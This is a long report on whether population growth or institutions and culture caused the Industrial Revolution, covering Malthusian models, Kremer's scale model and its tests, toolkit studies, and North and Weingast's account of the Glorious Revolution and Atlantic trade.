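# Did More Minds Cause the Industrial Revolution? Institutional and Cultural Explanations against Scale-Based Growth Theories

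## The rise of modern growth and the claim that more people caused it

The Industrial Revolution was the spread of machines, steam power and factories through the British economy between roughly 1750 and 1850. It began the era of modern economic growth, in which income per person and population both rise decade after decade. For most of history, both had grown very slowly or not at all. Scholars broadly agree on this outline but disagree about what caused the change.

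The scale explanation holds that a larger population produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, who had further ideas, so growth accelerated over thousands of years. Rival accounts attribute the acceleration to laws that protected property and rewarded inventors, to high British wages and cheap coal, to the culture of the Enlightenment, or to competition among Europe's many states.

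### Population and income since 10,000 BC

The U.S. Census Bureau compiles several demographers' estimates of world population in one table, with a low and a high figure for each date. The usual source for income is the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's reconstruction of past national incomes. Bolt and van Zanden, who work on the project, give world average incomes starting in 1820, in 2011 US dollars adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. The 2024 population figure below comes from the United Nations (2024).

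| Year | World population (millions) | World income per person (2011 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1–10 | no estimate |
| AD 1 | 170–400 | no estimate |
| 1000 | 254–345 | no estimate |
| 1500 | 425–540 | no estimate |
| 1750 | 629–961 | no estimate |
| 1800 | 813–1,125 | 1,174 (in 1820) |
| 1850 | 1,128–1,402 | 1,225 |
| 1900 | 1,550–1,762 | 2,212 |
| 1950 | 2,400–2,558 | 3,351 |
| Recent | 8,200 (in 2024) | 14,700 (in 2016) |

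World population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and 1700, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). At that rate, it doubles in about 1,700 years. It took nearly seven centuries to grow from a quarter of a billion to half a billion, a level it reached in the middle of the sixteenth century. Growing from 2.5 billion to 5 billion took only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987.

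The income column starts late because the evidence on income also starts late. No country has official statistics covering all of its output before 1900, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) notes, and scholars often infer early incomes from wages and the size of towns. Maddison wrote in *The World Economy* (2003) that the fullest evidence before 1820 is on population, and that growth in those centuries was largely extensive, meaning more people at about the same income. A post at Equitable Growth, an American research organization, describes two main ways to estimate world income in a year such as 1600. Economists can work backwards from population growth, on the theory that people multiply faster when they have more to eat, or they can follow Maddison and assume that incomes in Asia and Africa did not change from 1500 to 1820. Neither estimate is independent evidence that incomes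 were flat, because one is derived from that theory and the other assumes flat incomes in Asia and Africa.

The record is firmer from 1820. World income per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year up to 1870, by 1 percent from then to 1950, and by more than 2 percent between 1950 and 2016. In 1820, income per person was already $3,306 in Britain and $2,307 in western Europe as a whole, against $1,089 in East Asia and $929 in South and Southeast Asia. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty was $694 a year in the same dollars. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced the latest version of the database, finds pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration of the world economy until after that year.

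England was one of the pockets. *British economic growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) estimates that income per person there doubled between 1270 and 1700, which is still very slow. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts average growth at 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and only 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870, which includes the whole Industrial Revolution. The economy came to shrink less often and less severely, and Broadberry thinks this mattered more than any burst of faster growth. He also applies the economist Simon Kuznets's test, which counts growth as modern when population and income per person rise together. England's earlier gains came while its population was falling or flat, which left more land for each person.

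Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to remove that effect by estimating total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, from English wages and population. They found no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. They found less growth in medieval England than Broadberry did, and falling population explains only part of the difference. In both accounts, growth in England began well before the first factories.

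### The Malthusian economy

Thousands of years of invention, from irrigation to the windmill, left ordinary people about as poor as before. The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus published the standard explanation in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs the gains in output, so income per person stays near a fixed level. Mokyr and Voth, in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, reduce the theory to two assumptions: higher incomes raise births and lower deaths, and a larger population lowers income per person, because land is limited and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

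Suppose a valley holds 100 farmers who grow 10 sacks of grain each. Ten sacks is just enough for each adult to raise one child to adulthood, so the population holds steady. Then a better plough lets the same 100 farmers grow 12 sacks each. They eat better and raise an average of 1.2 children each to adulthood. The next generation has 120 farmers on the same land, and the harvest per farmer falls to 11 sacks.

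| Generation | Farmers | Sacks per farmer | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| First with the plough | 100 | 12.0 | 1,200 |
| Second | 120 | 11.0 | 1,315 |
| Third | 131 | 10.5 | 1,376 |
| In the long run | 144 | 10.0 | 1,440 |

The valley ends up with 44 more farmers and the old income.

The numbers follow the model in Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011). Income per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land and L the number of workers. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how sharply income falls as the number of workers rises; in the valley it is one half. Each adult spends a fraction γ of income on children, and a child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. Population stops changing when that number equals one, which happens at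 y = ρ/γ, whatever the level of technology. A better plough raises A, but in the long run L rises in the same proportion and y returns to its earlier level.

The fixed level can be above starvation. Anything that raises deaths or lowers births at a given income leaves the survivors better off. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and wages surged. Mokyr and Voth note that, by conventional measures, English living standards then reached a height they did not regain until the nineteenth century. Many women in western Europe also married late or never, which held down births and raised living standards more modestly.

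Ashraf and Galor tested the theory on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed differences in technology that population had not caused, so they used the date when each region took up farming, which they in turn predicted from the number of native wild plants and animals suitable for domestication. Regions with better technology or more productive land had much denser populations but not detectably higher incomes. The finding on density is stronger than the one on income, because income estimates for such early dates involve so much guesswork.

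Population growth also pulled incomes back towards their old level far more slowly than in the valley, where each generation closes about half the gap. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes in England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and that after a plague the population needed more than a century to make up half its loss. So a few centuries of modest progress could keep wages well above their long-run level. A prosperous spell in Song China or the Dutch Republic therefore neither refutes the Malthusian model nor shows that a society had escaped it for good.

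### Why a larger population might discover more

The valley example did not explain where the plough came from. The scale explanation tries to, and it relies on a difference between objects and ideas. A plough is a rival good because only one farmer can use it at a time, but its design is nonrival because any number of people can use the design at once. An extra person in the valley leaves less land for everyone else but takes nothing away from the stock of designs, and may add to it.

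If one person in a million hits on a useful improvement each year, ten million people produce ten improvements a year and a billion people produce a thousand. Because designs are nonrival, each of the billion people can use all thousand improvements. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built this reasoning into a model of world history in which any given person has a roughly constant chance of having a useful idea.

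In a Malthusian economy, the assumption creates a loop in which ideas raise the food supply, more food raises the population, and a larger population has ideas faster. The population's doubling time therefore shrinks, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays the same. Slate Star Codex's blog post *1960* gives a stylized example in which a world of 100 million people in AD 1 takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, then 125, reaching 1.6 billion in 1875. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy so that the projected path reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted such a curve to past population and, partly as a joke, predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That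 date has now passed with somewhat over 8 billion people alive.

Besides nonrivalry, the argument requires that ideas spread beyond where they originate, and that new ideas not become so much harder to find that having more people look for them only offsets the added difficulty. Even where population and growth are linked, the link may have nothing to do with invention. Mokyr and Voth point out that a denser population can also support better roads and canals, wider trade and a finer division of labour, all of which raise output with existing techniques.

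### The demographic transition

Kremer's loop has no equilibrium. The model avoids explosive growth only if, above some level of income, people have fewer children as they grow richer. This happened in the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so population surges until birth rates fall too.

In an influential explanation by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technological change makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with changing work. Parents who escape poverty can afford more children, and at first they have them. Later the reward for schooling matters more, and they have fewer children and invest more in each.

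World population growth peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved, Our World in Data reports. According to a summary of United Nations figures by IISD, a sustainable development institute, women worldwide had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 by 2024, and the average is below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable in more than half of all countries. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but the peak may come earlier. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes new work by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put the peak in 2056.

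Higher output therefore no longer leads to more people. Slate Star Codex links this to the world economy's doubling time, which stopped shrinking around 1960. Machines had replaced much of people's physical labor by then, but they did not produce new ideas. Rich societies can still train more researchers by educating a larger share of their population. This partly preserves the link between output and invention, but the share cannot rise forever.

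Software that does the work of a mind could restore the feedback loop, because money would buy computers, computers would run artificial researchers, and their discoveries would make more money. Some forecasts of AI-driven growth rely on this loop, so the debate about eighteenth-century Britain matters to people who study AI. A vast supply of artificial minds could restart the historical acceleration if the number of minds drove it, but might add much less if laws, prices or culture did. In that case, the outcome would depend on whether societies allow new ideas to be tried and used.

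### Institutions, culture and three separate questions

In this report, institutions are the rules, laws and organizations that shape what people gain or lose by their actions, such as patents, courts, parliaments and guilds. Culture means the beliefs, values and habits of mind that people learn from one another. One example is the conviction that nature follows regular laws that people can discover and exploit. The two categories sometimes overlap. Late marriage, for instance, was a custom, but it shaped people's prospects as firmly as many laws did.

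Much of the quarrel among these explanations comes from running three questions together.

The scale explanation most directly addresses why growth accelerated in the world as a whole. In Kremer's account, the Industrial Revolution continues a very long acceleration. Others see a phase change, a one-time shift to a faster kind of growth, which could happen even if population produced no ideas. The economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott modeled two ways of producing goods. The method that depends on land improves by 3.2 percent every 35 years, while the method that doesn't need land improves by 52 percent. At first only the land-based method is worth using. The other improves unused until it becomes competitive, and then an industrial revolution is inevitable. The model does not explain why the methods improve at these rates.

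An explanation of modern growth has to account for why it began around 1750 to 1850, and not in 1200 or 2100. Someone who believes growth had long been accelerating can answer that output eventually grew faster than people could multiply, so income per person had to rise. Institutional accounts need a reform at the right moment, so evidence about timing can seriously weaken them. Bouscasse and colleagues find productivity growth from 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. That revolution may have helped later growth, but it cannot have started the growth that was already under way.

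Differences in population between countries do not explain well why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Mokyr and Voth observe that larger countries did not grow faster, that Britain's population had barely risen in the half century before 1750, and that China's rose from 130 million to 420 million between 1650 and 1850 without an industrial revolution. A defender of scale-based theories can reply that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone within reach of them. But the theory then no longer predicts which country within that population industrializes first. One can consistently hold that population size explains why world growth accelerated, while British institutions, coal or culture explain why the acceleration began in Britain. Luck may also have mattered. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, new industries need large and risky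 investments, and two identical economies can end up on very different paths because the early ventures happened to pay off in one of them.

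## The scale explanation: more people produce more ideas

The economist Julian Simon argued in books of 1977 and 1981 that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Simon Kuznets had made a similar argument in 1960, adding that inventors do better when they cluster in cities, where they can trade ideas and specialize. Paul Romer gave the argument a stronger economic basis in 1990. Ideas are nonrival, so an invention costs the same to make whether ten people or ten million use it.

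By the early 1990s, most formal models of invention implied that more people would bring faster technological progress. Kremer (1993) observes in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that economists usually dismissed this implication as contrary to the facts. He set out to show that it fits long-run history rather well.

In an older theory, the economist Ester Boserup held that people adopt new techniques when the old ones can no longer feed a growing population. The scale explanation does not require this pressure. Kremer objects that if Boserup were right, rising incomes should have weakened the urge to invent, but incomes and invention rose together.

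### Kremer's model

Kremer joined the Malthusian economy to an idea production function, which is an equation giving the number of new ideas from the number of people seeking them and the ideas already known. Output Y depends on technology A, population L and land X:

Y = A · L^(1−α) · X^α

The exponent α measures how much land matters, and Kremer considers one third a generous estimate. The amount of land is fixed, so it can be set to 1. Dividing by L then gives income per person:

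y = A / L^α

Call the Malthusian level of income ȳ. If population adjusts quickly, income always equals ȳ, and technology alone determines how many people the land supports:

L = (A/ȳ)^(1/α)

Population grows 1/α times as fast as technology, so if α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

Next come the ideas. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. If b stands for research productivity per person, then:

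growth rate of A = b · L

Since population grows 1/α times as fast as technology:

growth rate of L = (b/α) · L

Under the scale explanation, a world with ten times as many people should have a population growth rate ten times as high, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If technology instead improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, population would grow exponentially, and its growth rate would not depend on its size.

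b may be lower for poor people than for rich people, since hungry farmers have little time to experiment, and extra people make everyone poorer. Kremer calculates that, with α at one third, an outside increase in population would slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. The objection matters even less over the long run. Population in the model grows because technology has already improved, so neither income nor research productivity falls as population rises.

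### Harder ideas and duplicated effort

The simple model also assumes that a given number of people can raise technology by 1 percent as easily in 1990 as in 1000 BC. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that growth rates should then have climbed along with population after the Second World War, and they did not. Kremer therefore adopted Jones's more general idea production function:

yearly increase in A = b · L^ψ · A^φ

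The exponent ψ describes what happens when more people look for ideas. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if contact, specialization and larger markets for inventions more than make up for the duplication. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search. If φ is 1, each person keeps adding the same percentage to technology, as in the simple model. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more people than the last.

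Applying the same Malthusian steps to this equation gives a population growth rate proportional to L raised to the power ψ − α(1−φ). The table shows some cases with α = 1/3.

| Assumption | ψ | φ | Power of L | Effect of doubling population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1 | doubles |
| Each person adds a fixed amount to technology | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | rises 59% |
| The same, with heavy duplication | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | rises 12% |
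| Ideas become harder to find very quickly | 1 | −2 | 0 | no change |

Acceleration continues even when both problems are considerable, and disappears only in the last row. This is because in a Malthusian economy, each 1 percent of progress also increases the number of inventors by about 3 percent, and those extra people can outweigh the added difficulty.

Once better technology no longer increases population, a constant population brings ever slower progress in percentage terms if φ is below 1. Steady progress then requires a growing population. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at ψn/(1−φ). Kremer assumed that total factor productivity was growing by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent. Combining this formula with the historical pattern, he got φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. These values depend on two round numbers and on treating the late twentieth century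 as a steady state, so they are more an illustration of the model than a measurement.

If technology had sped up by itself, with existing ideas leading to new ones regardless of population, ψ would be zero and φ would have to be about 4 to match the history of population. The doubling of technology since the Second World War should then have made it grow eight times as fast, which clearly did not happen.

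### How stagnation could end without a reform

In the simple model, income per person never rises because population adjusts at once to better technology. Kremer's fuller version drops the assumption of instant adjustment. As progress speeds up, population has to grow faster to keep income down, but it grows faster only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, and income per person takes off even if laws and beliefs stay the same.

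Kremer assumed that population growth slows at high incomes. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997) derives the slowdown from the idea that rapid technological change makes schooling worth paying for. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who argued that where farming never changes, children learn all they need by watching their parents.

In their model, parents above subsistence spend a fixed fraction γ of their time on children. Each child takes time τq, plus τe for each unit of education e, so parents have γ/(τq + τe·e) children, which means they have fewer children if they educate each one more. Parents choose no education while technology improves slowly, and begin to educate their children once the rate of progress passes a threshold.

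The speed of progress depends in turn on population and education. When the population is small, progress is slow, so nobody goes to school, and the economy stays Malthusian while the population slowly grows. At a medium size, an outcome with high education also becomes possible, but an economy that starts without schooling stays without it. Past a certain population, the outcome without schooling is no longer possible. Progress becomes fast enough that parents educate their children, which speeds up progress further. Births rise at first and fall later. A slow acceleration over thousands of years can therefore end in what looks like a sudden transition.

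The English evidence fits the later part of this explanation better than the beginning. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 9.1 years for those born between 1897 and 1906. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But factories were already spreading when the first group was born, so mass schooling can hardly have started the Industrial Revolution, though it may have sustained modern growth and reduced births.

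The role of population in the model also depends on the contestable assumption that faster technological change raises the return to education. Galor and Weil acknowledge that if the return depended on the level of technology instead, growth would take off even with a constant population. They prefer their assumption because the alternative requires new technology to have favored skilled workers throughout history, and in parts of the Industrial Revolution it favored unskilled workers.

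### The test on world population

Kremer tested his prediction on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990, comparing world population at the start of each interval with the population growth rate during it. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as his model implies, and population alone accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of Kremer's figures with the line's predictions.

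| Interval | Population at start (millions) | Predicted growth (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1200–1300 | 360 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1600–1650 | 545 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900–1920 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

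The two periods of zero growth coincide with disasters. The Mongols conquered China in the thirteenth century, and in the seventeenth the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe while the Ming dynasty collapsed. The shortfall after 1980 reflects lower birth rates. At today's population of 8.2 billion, the line would predict growth of more than 4 percent a year, several times the actual rate.

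The recent decades of fast growth account for much of the close fit. When Kremer gave long intervals more weight, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.50, but the share of variation that population explains fell to 62 percent. Three other sets of population estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. All of these series rely on archaeology and guesswork for the early periods, and scholars dispute how reliable they are.

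Kremer also looked for a break in the relationship at 1800. He found none in the full data, but he did find one when he left out the years after 1960. He thought it plausible that research productivity had risen around 1800, either for social and economic reasons or because several related inventions came together. Kremer therefore allowed for a separate cause of the Industrial Revolution in addition to the long acceleration.

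### Regions cut off by the sea

World history is a single case in which many things besides population changed, so Kremer's second test compares separate societies. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined Eurasia to the Americas, and Australia to Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. For more than 11,000 years these places exchanged almost no technology. If they started with similar techniques and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have developed technology faster.

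Kremer adjusted the model to match the density of Eurasia and Africa in 1500, and then calculated what it implied elsewhere.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
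| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | no estimate |

Technology around 1500 followed the same order as land area. Eurasia and Africa led. The Americas came next, with cities, farming and the elaborate calendars of the Maya and Aztecs. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered with a wide range of tools, while Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population had nothing to do with technology, the first four regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

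The ranking is the most striking evidence for the scale explanation, but it consists of five cases. The model also matches the numbers less closely than the ranking. It predicts about a sixth of the Americas' actual density, and it requires an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one in Kremer's world regression. Some of the gap may come from underestimating the population of 10,000 BC, or from treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to Eurasia.

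The biologist Jared Diamond instead attributes Eurasia's early lead to its having more wild plants and animals suitable for domestication. A large landmass is likely to hold more useful species as well as more people, so ranking landmasses by area cannot separate the two causes.

### Did better technology produce people or income?

Both of Kremer's tests use population as a measure of technology. That works only if better technology led to more people and left incomes about the same. Ashraf and Galor point out that Kremer did not test this assumption, and they test it using the 31 countries with income estimates for the year 1500. Among these countries, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with 1.34 percent higher population density and only 0.16 percent higher income. A 1 percent improvement in land quality went with 0.58 percent higher density and 0.04 percent higher income.

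The estimate of how the history of farming affected income is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero or as high as 0.4 percent. The results support the Malthusian half of Kremer's model but don't settle whether more people produce more ideas. As Ashraf and Galor note, the same pattern would appear if technology improved for reasons unrelated to population.

### Population and toolkits

Anthropologists have looked for an effect of population size on technology by counting tools. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, begins with Tasmania, where the islanders' toolkit had only about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had also lost some of their earlier technology. Seven thousand years ago, one site held three stone tools for every bone tool. Four thousand years ago the ratio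 was fifteen to one, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had vanished.

Henrich explains the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Every learner imitates the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few match or surpass the teacher through luck or by finding an improvement. If one learner in a hundred does so, a group of 500 will have about five such learners in each generation, while a group of 50 has a 60 percent chance of having none, in which case the best surviving skill declines. Complex skills are harder to copy, so they are lost first. The rising sea left Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from, and in Henrich's model this caused their harder techniques to decay.

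Islands in the Pacific allowed a more systematic comparison. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing equipment in ten island societies around the time of early European contact and found simpler equipment where populations were small. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as sixteen. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits.

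Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the whole approach. They argue that people in small societies learn many skills from their parents, and that Henrich's effect disappears when everyone learns only from a parent or when people copy whatever is most common. In Tasmania, they accept only the loss of bone points, which were simple to make. Tasmanians went on producing woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make.

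They then counted the studies that had tested population against at least one competing factor. Only two of the eight, the Pacific comparison and the comparison of farmers and herders, supported population as an explanation. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that surveys of hunter-gatherers in particular show this pattern. Both favorable studies covered people who grew or raised food, and neither controlled for specialization. A larger society can support specialists such as full-time canoe builders, who get more practice.

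This last objection weakens Henrich's argument more than Kremer's. If large populations have better tools because they can support specialists, population size still matters, in the way Kuznets described.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier builders. Flight distances improved over successive rounds only among those who saw one earlier builder's work, possibly because several designs were too much to remember. The research as a whole makes it plausible that very small, isolated groups struggle to keep complex skills. It provides little evidence on whether a world of 900 million people invents more than a world of 400 million, the comparison that matters for the Industrial Revolution.

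### What the theory predicts about a single country

The scale explanation makes predictions about the world as a whole and about regions with no contact between them, but not about countries that can learn from one another, however slowly. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is far richer. He argues that Belgium is rich because its education and institutions let it use technology invented elsewhere.

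In *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth*, Galor (2004) calls the escape from stagnation an inevitable by-product of the interaction between population and technology. He attributes differences in its timing partly to geography. Galor and Weil add that cultural differences and policies such as public schooling would affect how soon a country takes off. They also warn against applying their model to poor countries today, because those countries can import technology and medicine and do not depend on the size of their own population to develop them.

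The same reasoning weakens the case for any one government to encourage births. That country would suffer the crowding, while everyone could use the extra ideas. Kremer notes that individual countries may prefer to let families choose their own size and to use what other countries invent.

In Kremer's model, institutions affect b, research productivity per person. He expects differences in b to outweigh differences in population in comparisons between countries or over short periods, but assumes that good and bad institutions average out over many thousands of years, provided they do not depend on population. If b rose in eighteenth-century Britain and stayed high, the model can include the increase but does not explain its cause.

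## The institutional explanation: property rights, limited government and rewards for inventors

The institutional explanation is mainly about b, each person's research productivity in Kremer's model. Under this explanation, people invest and invent more when they expect to keep what they earn, so secure property rights and limits on rulers can increase growth even if the population stays the same.

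Suppose a mill costs £100 to build and earns £10 a year, a return of 10 percent. If there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that the king will seize both the mill and the year's earnings, the expected return falls to 4.5 percent. An investor who can lend money safely at 5 percent will not build the mill. The fear of seizure prevents the investment even if the king never seizes anything.

Because ideas are nonrival, inventors also face the risk that competitors will copy a successful machine without paying for the years of failed attempts behind it. The economist Douglass North argued in 1981 that technology had improved slowly for most of history largely because inventors had no systematic property rights in their inventions.

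### The Glorious Revolution and the king's promises

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, applied this reasoning to England. They began with the problem that nobody can force a ruler to repay his debts. In peacetime, his wish to borrow again may be enough to make him repay. But in a war that threatens his throne, he needs money immediately more than he needs the ability to borrow later. Lenders foresee this, so they charge him more or refuse to lend. A ruler can therefore gain from rules that prevent him from breaking his promises.

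The Stuart kings, who ruled England from 1603, faced few such rules and had too little money. In 1617 the Crown's revenue was £450,000 and its spending was £486,000. The Crown sold land, which reduced its future income, and forced wealthy subjects to lend. That year James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, which bankrupted many of them.

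The Crown also sold monopolies over established trades such as soap and starch. North and Weingast consider this worse than a 100 percent tax on profits, because existing producers lost the value of their past investments as well as their future earnings. Parliament and the ordinary courts objected, but the king could dismiss judges and turn to the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse rulings against him.

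Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, shortly before the Civil War. The monarchy then fell and did not return until 1660. The later Stuarts rewrote town charters to keep their opponents out of Parliament, and James II then turned against his own supporters too. In 1688 both groups joined to replace him with William of Orange, the Dutch head of state, and William's wife Mary.

After the revolution, only Parliament could approve new taxes, and it could check how the king spent the money. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them. Parliament had already dethroned two kings, so its threat to remove a third was believable. In return for these limits, Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight France, which removed much of his motive for seizing property.

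North and Weingast argue that Parliament was unlikely to abuse its new power as the kings had abused theirs, because spending needed the agreement of both Crown and Parliament, independent judges heard disputes, and many members of Parliament owned the kind of property that an arbitrary government would seize.

The clearest change was in government borrowing. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and new loans would have been hard to raise.

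| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest rate on borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30% (short-term loans only) |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 14% (in 1693) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (in 1721) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (in 1739) |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national output to about 40 percent in nine years. Lenders clearly came to trust the government more, but it is less clear that investors in mills and workshops felt safer. North and Weingast point to the growth of banks and of trading in short-dated securities, which rose from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. They admit that information on the wider economy is too sparse for a major test, and that English common law might eventually have restrained the Stuarts without a revolution.

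### Atlantic trade and the power of merchants

Spanish and Portuguese merchants also had reasons to want a weaker king, but they did not get one. *The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2005) attributes the difference to who profited from Atlantic trade, meaning trade and colonization in the Americas, the slave trade, and trade with Asia via the Atlantic. In England and the Netherlands, much of the money went to merchants outside the royal circle, who used it to fight for limits on the monarchy. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled the trade, so the profits strengthened the crown.

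"The Rise of Europe" measures development mainly by the percentage of people living in towns, because early income figures are unreliable. It also scores the limits on each country's ruler from 1, for no regular limits, to 7, for a ruler who shared power with bodies at least as strong. It counts Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as the Atlantic traders.

| Group | Living in towns, 1500 | 1700 | 1800 | Limits on ruler, 1500 | 1700 | 1800 |
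|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic traders | 10.1% | 14.5% | 19.8% | 1.75 | 1.83 | 4.00 |
| Rest of western Europe | 11.4% | 13.1% | 16.9% | 1.99 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Eastern Europe | 4.0% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

By 1850 the urban share of the population had grown about 8.5 percentage points more in the Atlantic trading countries than in other European countries. This estimate controls for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. The Atlantic trading countries had no significant lead before 1500, when Atlantic trade was tiny. Leaving out Britain cuts the effect by about half.

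Countries that were going to grow anyway might have been more likely to take up ocean trade, so Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the test using the length of each country's Atlantic coast relative to its land area, which is fixed by geography. This measure accounts for about 6.5 points of the 12-point gap in urban growth between the Netherlands and Italy. Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland cities, so access to the sea was not enough by itself.

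The profits were too small to explain much of this growth directly, since trade between western Europe and the rest of the world came to less than 4 percent of western European output before 1800. But the profits were large enough to pay for a rebellion. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that English profits from Atlantic trade averaged about £500,000 a year between 1651 and 1675, in 1600 prices. The English government's revenue in 1600 was about the same. Merchants gave William of Orange perhaps £800,000 in 1688, enough to pay for a sizable army.

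Their main regression tests whether Atlantic trade helped more where rulers already faced limits, using each country's average score for 1400 and 1500. Among the Atlantic traders, the additional growth in the urban share is:

0.021 × difference in initial score × growth in the logarithm of Atlantic trade

The Netherlands scored 3 for limits on its rulers, and the lowest possible score was 1. The logarithm of trade rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800. The urban share in a country like the Netherlands should have grown by 15.7 percentage points more (0.021 × 2 × 3.74 = 0.157) than in a trading country with an unchecked ruler. That is more than the whole urban share of the Atlantic traders in 1700. At the lowest score, trade brought no detectable gain. Limits on rulers without Atlantic trade also did little, which fits the experience of Venice and Genoa.

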